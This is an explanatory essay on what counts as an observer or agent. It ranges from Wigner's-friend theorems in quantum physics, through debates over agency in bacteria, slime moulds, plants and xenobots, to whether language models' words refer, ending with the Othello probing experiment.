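In physics, what counts as an observer affects what happens in an experiment. Quantum theory describes an isolated system by a wave function, which can combine several possible results in a superposition. The wave function changes smoothly until the system is measured. In the textbook account it then "collapses" to a single result, but the theory doesn't specify what counts as a measurement.

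In 1961, Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a quantum system inside a closed laboratory. The friend sees one definite result, but if Wigner, outside, applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, the equations describe the friend as being in a superposition of having seen each result. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that the friend "was in a state of suspended animation" until asked (quoted in Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2022, *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*). He concluded that a conscious being must play a different role in quantum mechanics from a measuring instrument.

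John Bell ridiculed the idea that physics needs a special kind of observer. In *Against "Measurement"* (1990), he asked whether the wave function of the universe first collapsed when a single-celled creature appeared, after billions of years, or only later, when there was somebody with a PhD. Any qualification we pick for an observer looks arbitrary as a law of nature.

In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, any physical system, even a single particle, can be an observer if it interacts with another system in the right way, as Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) explain in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*. But results are then facts only relative to a system. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the friend's result can be definite for the friend but not for Wigner, and there is no further fact about which of them is right.

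### A test with a friend inside

*A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) turned the puzzle into something physicists can test. In the simplest version, Charlie and Bob each receive one of two entangled particles, whose results are linked as quantum theory predicts. Charlie, the friend, measures his particle in a closed laboratory and gets +1 or −1. Alice, who is outside, then chooses at random what to do. She either asks Charlie what he saw and records that as her own result, or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory, and measures the particle in a different way. Bob, far away, also chooses between two measurements.

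Write ⟨A₁B₂⟩ for the average product of their results when Alice makes choice 1 and Bob makes choice 2, and so on. If Charlie's result is a single fact for everyone, and neither Alice's choice nor Bob's is correlated with events it could not have influenced, then

−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2

To see why, we can first take only the runs in which Charlie gets +1. When Alice asks him, she also records +1, so the first two terms add up to m₂ − m₁, where m₁ and m₂ are Bob's average results for his two measurements. For any results a and b of +1 or −1, −ab = 1 − |a + b|. The last two terms therefore add up to at most 2 − |m + m₁| − |m + m₂|, where m is Alice's average result when she reverses the laboratory. Since |m + m₁| + |m + m₂| is at least |m₁ − m₂|, the total cannot exceed 2. The same reasoning applies to the runs in which Charlie gets −1. The argument holds only if Charlie's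 result exists even when Alice erases it and Bob's averages don't depend on what Alice chooses.

Quantum theory predicts that each of the four terms can contribute 1/√2, for a total of about 2.83. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) gives this theorem the same standing as Bell's theorem about distant particles, because it is precise, doesn't depend on any particular theory and is testable in principle.

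An early experiment exceeded the limit, but its "friend" was the path of a single photon. Anyone who agrees with Rovelli that a photon can observe should accept that, apart from technical loopholes, at least one of the assumptions is false. Most people would say instead that the experiment had no observer. Laux and Cavalcanti therefore used friends that do slightly more, running as small circuits on an IBM quantum computer. One records a result and sets a switch accordingly. Another uses its recorded result to set a bet of either 1/4 or 3/4 on the next one. Ideally, a circuit would exceed the limit by 0.83. The switching circuit exceeded the limit by 0.47 and the betting circuit by 0.31, and the extra noise in a more complex circuit could explain the difference between them.

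Alice and Bob were parts of the same chip, but a rigorous test of the longest circuit would need them to be about 1.8 km apart. The circuits are also very limited observers. They calculate no probabilities as they run, because the experimenters worked out the betting rule beforehand. Laux and Cavalcanti take their idea of an agent from Russell and Norvig, whose definition includes pocket calculators.

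### A computer whose thoughts are real

Wiseman and colleagues instead propose a friend whom few people could dismiss. QUALL-E would be an artificial intelligence that converses as well as a person and runs on a quantum computer. It would observe a particle, think about the result and send Alice a message. Alice would either read the message or send it back unread and have the computer run in reverse. Their theorem shows that six assumptions cannot all be true, although physicists have proposed at least one approach that rejects each:

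| Assumption | What it means | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A properly randomised choice is not correlated with relevant events outside its future light cone, where no signal from it could arrive | Hidden-variable theories |
| Physical Supervenience | A thought depends on physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or processor | A version of many worlds with a single non-physical mind |
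| Ego Absolutism | "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", not just real relative to a world or an observer | Everett's many worlds, Rovelli, QBism |
| Friendliness | If a system shows independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Theories in which wave functions collapse spontaneously |
| Human-level AI | It can run on a digital computer | Roger Penrose |
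| Universal quantum computing | It is possible at very large scale and high speed | Theories in which thinking causes collapse |

QUALL-E displays human-level ability, so Friendliness implies that its thought about the result is as real as mine. Ego Absolutism is the assumption that my thoughts are absolutely real, so QUALL-E's thought is too. Physical Supervenience places that thought in the computer at a particular time, and Local Agency then makes it independent of Alice's and Bob's choices. Together, these four assumptions limit the total to 2. But if the two technological assumptions are true, someone could build QUALL-E, perform the experiment and get about 2.83, which contradicts that limit.

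Under Friendliness, QUALL-E counts as having real thoughts because of what it can do, much as it would under Turing's test. Wiseman and colleagues treat such ability as sufficient for real thoughts but not necessary, so they do not deny that a dog or a photon observes. If Friendliness were rejected, whether a system has real thoughts would depend on the physical process behind the conversation as well as the conversation itself. In spontaneous-collapse theories, for example, QUALL-E could remain in a superposition of two trains of thought, with nothing to make either one actual, while a person who gave exactly the same answers would have definite thoughts.

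Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, finds a gap in the argument. There might be one QUALL-E before the observation, two after it, and one again after the reversal. Each of the two would have an absolutely real thought about a different result, so there would be no single result for the inequality to constrain. This resembles the many-worlds interpretation, but Kent proposes it within a single world, where Alice is never duplicated. The theorem needs a further assumption to exclude this possibility.

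Kent also doubts that thought without consciousness is enough to make a system an observer. Wiseman and colleagues avoid the word "consciousness" because people disagree about what it is and whether machines could have it. But they support Ego Absolutism with Descartes's point that I am surer of my own thoughts than of anything else, and that certainty seems to come from being aware of them. If QUALL-E solved problems without any experience, I could accept that it processes information as well as I do and still doubt that its thoughts are real in the way mine are. This objection seems right about the motivation for Ego Absolutism, though the theorem would still follow from its assumptions.

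The experiment is a long way off because it needs a quantum computer that can run an entire mind backwards. Wiseman and colleagues first estimated that QUALL-E would take almost 600 years to think what a person thinks in a second, although they describe improvements that might bring it up to human speed. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) still describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future. QUALL-E would also have to consent, since it might object to having a second of its life reversed.

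### Registering, modelling and thinking

These accounts require three different abilities. A system *registers* something if its state comes to depend on that thing, as a photon's path can depend on its polarisation. It *models* something if its states also respond to new evidence the way beliefs about that thing should, as the coin counter's do. It *thinks* about something if it can consider what it has registered and tell others about it, as QUALL-E could.

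Rovelli requires only that a system register something. Laux and Cavalcanti also require it to use what it registers to decide what to do next. Friston and Virgo and colleagues are concerned with modelling, although a Markov blanket alone guarantees little more than a boundary through which a system could register things. QBism, which treats quantum states as an agent's own expectations, requires a particular kind of modelling. According to *The view from a Wigner bubble* (2020), a QBist agent must be able to use quantum theory to guide its actions, and a relatively simple AI program could do that. Maturana requires thinking, in the form of describing one's own descriptions, and limits this to living systems. Wiseman and colleagues treat thinking as sufficient but not necessary, and Wigner required consciousness as well.

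A system can be an observer in the first two senses without being an agent. A coin counter with no output models its coin but takes no action. Virgo and colleagues call such a machine a "reasoner" and suggest reserving "agent" for a machine that one can also interpret as acting on its beliefs, possibly in pursuit of goals.

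## Do bacteria, slime moulds and plants qualify?

The coin counter stores what it registers but does nothing with it, whereas a bacterium registers sugar and swims. Whether that makes it an agent depends partly on facts about bacteria and partly on what "agent" means. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four meanings:

- **Minimal:** the immediate cause of what the system does lies inside it. When a rat moves its paw to a lever, the rat does something. When a scientist moves the paw, it doesn't.
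- **Intelligent:** the system senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response, as in Russell and Norvig's textbook.
- **Rational:** its choices are consistent in the way economists require. For example, if it takes A over B and B over C, it also takes A over C.
- **Intentional:** its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does.

Almost every organism is an agent in the minimal and intelligent senses, but a heart also counts as a minimal agent and a thermostat as an intelligent one. Okasha thinks a bacterium is clearly not an intentional agent. He finds rational agents mostly among animals with nervous systems, such as butterflies choosing which plant to lay their eggs on.

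Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the practice of treating them *as if* they were. A biologist may say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This can be a good summary of why evolution favoured the behaviour even if the rat has no such thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha says he suspects that "agency" is often only "a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond to circumstances in different ways.

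### How a bacterium remembers

*E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so its runs in a good direction last longer, though it doesn't steer towards food. To do this, it has to compare current conditions with recent ones.

Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the comparison in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution that contained more of an attractive substance, spread evenly so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while before they went back to tumbling as usual.

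The memory is chemical. When an attractive substance binds to receptors on the cell, it quiets an enzyme that triggers tumbling. Other enzymes slowly attach small tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and these bring the tumbling back. The number of tags therefore lags behind the concentration and records what it was a few seconds ago. In a simplified version, the more the concentration c exceeds the recorded value m, the less the cell tumbles. Suppose c and m both start at 1, c jumps to 2 and stays there, and m closes half the gap at each step. The difference c − m is 1, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the reduction in tumbling fades. If the cell is swimming up a gradient, c keeps rising, m never catches up and the run continues.

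Macnab and Koshland's bacteria seem to have made a mistake, since they behaved as if they were heading somewhere better when they were not. On Millikan's theory their inner state was false, because such a state helped earlier bacteria only when the direction was better. One could answer, as with the magnets of Dretske's bacteria, that the state correctly registered a rise in concentration. Potter and Mitchell (2022) side with Millikan's approach in *Naturalising Agent Causation*. They argue that *E. coli* has this system because swimming up such gradients helped millions of earlier generations, and that the signal therefore has a meaning for the whole cell.

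Enactivists count a bacterium as an agent if its swimming depends on its metabolism. Julius Adler found in 1969 that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, so their swimming did not depend on whether the sugar fed them. But *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to the cell's own energy production, which fits the enactive account better. The same cell may therefore meet the enactive condition in only some of its swimming.

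Bacteria do less well on Kenton and colleagues' test. If an experimenter made the sugar poisonous, a single bacterium would keep swimming towards it, much as the thermostat keeps switching on the cooler. A population can do better, and *Learning in a simple biological system* mentions evidence that populations of *E. coli* anticipate changes in their surroundings. When a mammal swallows the bacteria, they get warm before they run short of oxygen, and Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues found in 2008 that warming alone makes them prepare for low oxygen. That link weakened after the researchers let bacteria evolve under a different pairing of temperature and oxygen. By the reasoning Kenton and colleagues apply to the thermostat and its designers, the agent here would be the bacterium together with the selection that shaped it.

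### Slime moulds that slow down in advance

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can spread over many centimetres, but it is a single cell with many nuclei. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues let slime moulds creep along in warm, damp air and gave them three short spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time. When the next spell was due, the researchers kept the air warm and damp, and many of the slime moulds slowed down anyway. The researchers suggested that the cell contains many chemical rhythms of different lengths, and that regular cool, dry spells bring the rhythms of matching length into step, where they remain when the next spell is due.

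Slime moulds can also stop avoiding something harmless. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, describes an experiment in which the only way to food was a bridge containing quinine, a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid. The avoidance faded over five days of crossings. To check whether tiredness or dulled senses explained this, the experimenters also used caffeine. Slime moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. In a follow-up study, the learned response survived when a slime mould fused with a genetically identical one. Biologists still know little about how this works, according to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*.

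Dennett could say that the slime mould expects the cold, because this predicts a slowdown that nobody could predict from the current air temperature. Explaining the slowdown by chemical rhythms doesn't refute him, any more than the Martians' physics did. Millikan's theory instead requires that slowing down in advance helped earlier slime moulds. If it didn't, the slowdown may, like the thumping of the heart, be a by-product, in this case of rhythms that the cell has for other reasons.

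The quinine experiment is hard to reconcile with Barbieri's view that only animals with brains can interpret. The slime mould has the memory he requires, and it responds differently to quinine after crossing it safely. Barbieri could deny that this amounts to drawing a conclusion from limited evidence, but then he would need to explain how it differs from what an animal does when it gets used to a harmless bitter taste.

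### Stentor's series of responses

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds and anchors itself by its narrow end. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Jennings squirted irritating particles at one. It first bent away. When the particles kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs around its mouth, and then contracted. Finally it let go and swam off. An attempt to repeat this in the 1960s failed, but it used a different species that swims away more readily. Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena went back to Jennings's species, used plastic beads, and in 2019 reported a similar order of responses, though not every cell showed every response. When a cell either contracted again or let go, the two were about equally likely.

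This is a better candidate for agency than a bacterium's run, because the cell has several ways of dealing with one problem and tends to try the least demanding ones first. On Walsh's ecological account, having a goal consists in behaving this way. It also looks like the conflict between options that Kull requires for interpretation. But the even odds are what one would expect if a chance event in the cell determined the response, so Kull would have to explain how a choice inside a cell differs from a chance event. Counting how often the cell does each thing can't show the difference.

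*Stentor* also gets used to harmless taps and stops contracting. A very simple mechanism could produce this. Suppose each tap adds 1 unit of some substance, half of the substance disappears before the next tap, and the cell contracts less as the amount grows. The amount after each tap is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. If the taps come half as often, three-quarters disappears between taps, and the amount levels off at about 1.33. The build-up and loss of one substance would therefore be enough to make the cell get used to frequent taps more thoroughly than to rare ones.

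UC San Francisco's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production speed up the cell's learning, the opposite of their effect in animals.

A leaky store less easily explains how a cell could learn to connect two events, and for most of the twentieth century biologists thought single cells couldn't do it. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with edible bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, and the cells later gathered on the bare wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that biologists dismissed Gelber's results too readily. Refractor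 has since reported on a preprint in which Gershman and colleagues present evidence of such learning in *Stentor*. Other laboratories can test this by presenting the same two stimuli unpaired. If the cells still respond in the same way, they have not learned a connection.

### The peas and the fan

A pea seedling grows towards light without learning to. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tested whether it could learn to treat a breeze as a sign of light. They grew each seedling in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm, and a blue light came on an hour later. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for half the seedlings, and always in the opposite arm for the rest. The researchers varied the fan's arm from session to session.

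When the seedlings reached the fork on the fourth day, the researchers left the 19 control plants in the dark, and all of them grew towards the arm where the light had last been. The 26 test plants got the fan without the light, placed so that a plant following its training would grow away from the last light. Of those trained with fan and light together, 62% grew towards the fan, while 69% of those trained with the two apart grew away from it.

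Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and had an independent observer score them without knowing how each had been trained. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, compares the results as follows, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan made no difference:

| Fan and light during training | Gagliano and colleagues: test + control plants | p | Markel: test + control plants | p |
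|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 13 + 10 | 0.0027 | 61 + 60 | 0.335 |
| Opposite arms | 13 + 9 | 0.0017 | 42 + 40 | 0.387 |

Markel's control plants grew only slightly more often towards the side where light had last appeared. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, reply that an experiment on learning needs a stimulus that reliably produces a response, as food makes a dog salivate. If light didn't attract Markel's plants, they had nothing to connect with the fan. Gagliano and colleagues suggest that light had leaked between tubes that were too close together.

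Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, finds the original control plants more puzzling. Most experiments on growth towards light expose plants to light from one side for at least three hours, but these plants had one hour of light, mostly from above, after earlier sessions on the other side. Markel accepts that his plants stood closer together but argues that each got most of its light from its own tube. He also used a different variety of pea, because the original was unavailable, and excluded about 40% of his plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

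Markel's result is weak evidence that peas can't learn, because the plants hardly showed the response the method depends on. But the original result is weaker than its p values suggest. In the first experiment, 17 of the 26 test plants grew in the direction predicted from their training. Random growth would produce 17 or more about 8% of the time. The small p values come from comparing these plants with controls that all grew towards the last light. A fan that merely disturbed growth towards light would produce a similar difference. Markel raised this possibility and tried to check it. In a second experiment, most test plants trained during their normal day also grew towards the fan, which supports learning, but only a successful replication could settle the question.

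Other evidence for learning in plants is mixed. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier experiments, mostly from the 1960s. The review found some positive results but no successful replications. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that after paired exposure to ultrasound and drought, one stimulus alone changed gene activity in the same way as the other. This experiment used a different plant and a different measure, so it doesn't replicate the pea experiment. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without. Vishton and Bartosh then changed the length of the days to check whether the plants were tracking the number of light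 periods or only the time.

If the pea result held up, it would change the outcome of some tests. The same breeze would attract one plant and repel another, depending on what the breeze had previously led to, so a pea would pass Kenton and colleagues' test, which a thermostat fails. The result would also give Kull an example of a plant whose learned and inborn responses conflict. Peas would still not meet Davidson's criteria, because they have no language and no concept of a mistake.

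Many disputes about plants are about how to interpret evidence that both sides accept. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* gives the example of thale cress, a small weed that changes its defences in response to the vibrations of a chewing insect but not to other vibrations. Nobody seriously disputes this. A biosemiotician would say that the vibrations are a sign of the insect, and that a plant that responds to them when they come from a loudspeaker has misread them. A physiologist can accept the same findings and call the response sophisticated chemistry.

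### Levin's worms and xenobots

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, attributes goals to systems both larger and smaller than a whole organism. He counts a system as having a goal if it can reach the same outcome by different routes, and he compares systems by the size of their goals in space and time. A bacterium pursues sugar a short distance and a few seconds away, while the cells of an embryo jointly build a limb. In his view, cells pursue large goals by sharing electrical and chemical signals, and a cancer cell has gone back to goals of its own. Thoughtforms Life's *Self-constructing bodies, collective minds* applies the idea to "anatomical goals" and discusses how researchers can rewrite them.

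Levin's main evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut out the middle sections of worms and briefly blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange signals. About a quarter grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The researchers had not changed the worms' DNA. Levin concludes that a pattern of voltages across the body stores the shape the cells are trying to build, and that a normal-looking worm can carry an altered target.

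The experiment shows that something other than DNA affects the shape of the regrown worm and persists for a long time. It is less clear that this is a goal. On a theory of selected function, the pattern's function is to produce one head, so a worm with two has malfunctioned. Levin would say it reached a different goal. But if the only evidence for a goal is the shape that results, every worm reaches its goal by definition. Measuring the voltages before the worm regrows anything would avoid this problem, if they predicted the number of heads.

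Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells. Sam Kriegman, Levin and colleagues introduced them in 2020, using a computer to find shapes that would move when built from skin and heart-muscle cells. Later xenobots were made of skin cells and swam with cilia. In 2021 the team put some in a dish of loose frog cells. The xenobots pushed the cells into piles as they swam, and some piles developed into new swimming xenobots, though the process soon died out.

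No frog's ancestors reproduced this way, so the pile-making has no selected function, although the cilia do. On the enactive view, the individual cells maintain themselves, but the clump does so only weakly, because it lives on stored yolk and doesn't feed.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test that would limit Levin's claims. A thing is a *candidate* for having goals if it can maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. If it has to be in a particular position within something larger to do so, the goals belong to the larger thing. Whole organisms pass, as do many cells and a colony of honeybees. A gene fails because a cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. Organs and most tissues also fail, since a transplanted heart, for example, needs careful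 reconnection.

This explains why it seems natural to attribute goals to a bacterium but not to a liver. However, the answer depends on which environment counts as normal, and Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. A xenobot, for example, has no normal environment except the dish people made for it. Bourrat and Barron also accept that biologists may speak of goals in things that fail the test, because "the heart is for pumping blood" is useful shorthand. They criticise Levin for not making clear whether he means such talk literally.

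### Does biology need the word?

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne deny that agency is an empirically meaningful property of organisms in general. They think mechanisms explain how an organism does something, and natural selection explains why the result tends to be useful. In their view, saying that a wound heals because the animal has that goal adds nothing, since it doesn't predict when healing will fail. They also argue that switching between behaviours doesn't show that an organism chooses. *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to lactose, but some chemical mixtures also switch between patterns. They think only creatures with complex nervous systems, such as people who invent games, have goals that selection doesn't set.

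Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and told Quanta Magazine that it isn't all-or-nothing. Potter and Mitchell describe eight respects in which systems can differ. An agent keeps itself apart from its surroundings, persists, is active without outside prompting, and works as an integrated whole. The physics of its smallest parts allows more than one outcome, and the same higher-level state can exist in many physical arrangements. Its history has shaped what its states mean, and things are good or bad for it as a whole.

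The condition about physical arrangements supports Potter and Mitchell's claim that the organism, and not just its molecules, causes what it does. A neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time. Many different patterns of signals meet that condition, so they conclude that the cause is the higher-level fact that enough signals arrived. In a simpler case, a bacterium's tumbling depends on roughly how many tags its receptors carry, not on exactly which receptors carry them. This is a good argument against explaining everything by the smallest parts, but DiFrisco and Gawne can accept it. They already allow large-scale causes, such as the voltage of a whole cell, and see no reason to call these agency.

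They argue against degrees of agency by pointing out that birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, yet nobody says that those dinosaurs could fly a little. This is a good objection to crediting bacteria with a small amount of human deliberation, but a weaker one to Potter and Mitchell's view, because a bacterium does not maintain itself only partially. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) likewise makes agency a matter of degree without appealing to deliberation, tying it to how far a system's internal hierarchy controls what the system does.

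Defenders of the concept also object that DiFrisco and Gawne have picked an easy target. The biologist Sonia Sultan told Quanta Magazine that her view of agency involves only physical processes and no conscious desire. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that it would be bold to claim that mechanisms and selection can't explain agency, but says the critics' target is too broad.

DiFrisco and Gawne are right that "because of its agency" is not an explanation, but that doesn't make the concept empty. Calling an animal a predator doesn't explain how it catches prey, yet biologists can still learn something by comparing predators. "Agent" would be useful in the same way if the things it groups together turned out to share more than the features used to classify them as agents.

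DiFrisco and Gawne say that a goal would count against their view if it differed from anything selection would predict and led to predictions that experiments confirmed. Researchers could look for such a goal in xenobots by making the loose cells less sticky, so that swimming around no longer gathers them into piles. If the xenobots found another way to gather the cells, past selection for making new xenobots couldn't be the reason, and it would be hard to avoid saying that they were trying to gather them. If they went on swimming as before, the piles were a by-product of swimming.

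Potter suggests developing measurements for different dimensions of agency, and the results could count against Mitchell. Researchers might find that activity, integration and flexibility vary independently across organisms, and that combining them predicts nothing beyond what each predicts alone. Biologists would then do better to study those properties separately and drop the word "agency".

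## Do language models mean anything by the signs they process?

Biologists and semioticians disagree about whether bacteria or plants handle signs at all. Language models clearly do, because they are trained on words that people wrote to tell each other things. The dispute about models is whether the words still mean something when a model produces them, or only when somebody reads them.

### The octopus and the bear

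In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable. It is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

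The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B often gave. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what the words refer to. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

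Their argument rests on a definition of meaning as a relation M between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Meaning can be defined as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language. For example, it pairs the words "Open the window!" with the speaker's wish to have a particular window opened. Understanding an expression then means getting from the words to the intent. Text contains only the expressions, and adding more text does not supply the intents.

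Bender and Koller also use the story of the bear to predict that a system trained only on text will eventually fail at some task that requires connecting words with things. This prediction has not held up well against later models, which can give A sensible advice about the bear and do much harder things. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to reuse old replies to similarly worded messages, but there was no old reply to this problem. The octopus also had much less to learn from, since it heard only two people, while a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears.

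These successes don't refute the claim about meaning, because geometry requires no contact with physical objects such as coconuts, and current models learn from more than text prediction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these models to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so better performance alone is unlikely to end the disputes.

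Bender and Koller allowed that extra kinds of training data could supply some meaning. They imagined a model that learns from all the Java code on a public website and then has to run a program. They thought it would fail because code doesn't show what happens when it runs. But they conceded that some of the code consists of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, which could give a suitably equipped learner part of the missing connection between code and what it does. The software-repair agent's test results are a better source, and by Bender and Koller's reasoning, training on them could teach a model something about what code means.

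### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that the form of a word doesn't determine what it refers to, but they argue that a model's training text is more than form because its words have a history.

Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He has just read it in a short article and knows nothing else about Peano. Gödel actually proved this. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside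 the speaker's head. In a similar example from Hilary Putnam, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

If this is right, a model's lack of experience with coconuts doesn't stop its word "coconut" from referring to them. Whether the word refers depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does, or only produces matching shapes, as the ants do. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model looks more like Luke, since it uses language in ordinary ways, but they leave the question open. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a screen of text. Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, which is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out of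 the chamber, so the example doesn't show that a model can refer too.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a name requires an intention. According to Kripke, a founder of externalism, the borrower must intend to use the name for whatever the community uses it for. Mandelkern and Linzen had already answered that any such intention must be very undemanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. Ants lack even this minimal intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen consider language models a hard case.

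The argument from history gives more support to the claim that a model's words refer than to the claim that the model means something by them. The words in a printed book refer to things because of their history, yet the book doesn't mean anything by them. Mandelkern and Linzen draw this distinction and claim only that the model's *words* may refer. Showing that the model means something by its words requires looking at what it does with them.

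Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to the model's internal states. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say, and a model can be part of the same chain of communication. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the model's states to have the function of being true to the world, so adding a camera may not help. The program CLIP learned to connect words with images by matching pictures with captions, but they see nothing in that training that gives its states this function, as rewarding truthful answers might.

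### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that this whole approach starts in the wrong place. They begin with an everyday observation: if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then reason as follows:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
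3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They treat the steps to this conclusion as reasonable inferences that strong evidence could overturn, and they leave consciousness aside. The conclusion is unusually broad, because most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes.

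Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on text doesn't understand, because understanding requires a connection with the world that the model lacks. Cappelen and Dever reverse this argument, starting from the claim that ChatGPT does understand and concluding that it must have whatever connection understanding requires. They point out that nobody needed a theory of reference to know that people can talk about Paris. They also think that the experience of hundreds of millions of users is much stronger evidence than philosophers' reactions to a story about an octopus or the Chinese Room.

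Cappelen and Dever are right that a reaction to a strange story is weak evidence, but their starting point already includes the disputed claim that ChatGPT understands questions. Everybody can observe that it produces the word "Paris", but saying that it understood the question is an interpretation. Bender and Koller note that people became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program. If people tend to see understanding in anything that answers fluently, a hundred million users with that tendency provide little more evidence than one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories of language build in assumptions about human speakers, but finds that the two leave some questions unexplored.

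Cappelen and Dever also deny that studying a model's internal workings can reveal its mental states. That seems too pessimistic, because such studies can at least distinguish between explanations of the same answer.

### A board inside the network

The clearest experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves until it could predict legal next moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how the researchers looked for a board inside it:

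1. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer, as it processed a game.
2. They trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to work out from these numbers what was on each square. It recovered the whole board.
3. They changed the activations so that they encoded a different board, for example one with a disc turned over. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one.

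The probe's success proves little by itself, because a powerful probe might work out the board from the list of moves even if the network hasn't, and a network can contain information that it never uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues dealt with the first worry by showing that a very simple probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. This kind of probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose two activations are (2, 1) and the weights for one square are (1, −1). The score is 2 − 1 = 1, and a positive score means "mine". Subtracting the weights from the activations gives (1, 2), whose score is −1, which means "yours". Changing activations in this way altered the network's predicted moves, which answers the second worry.

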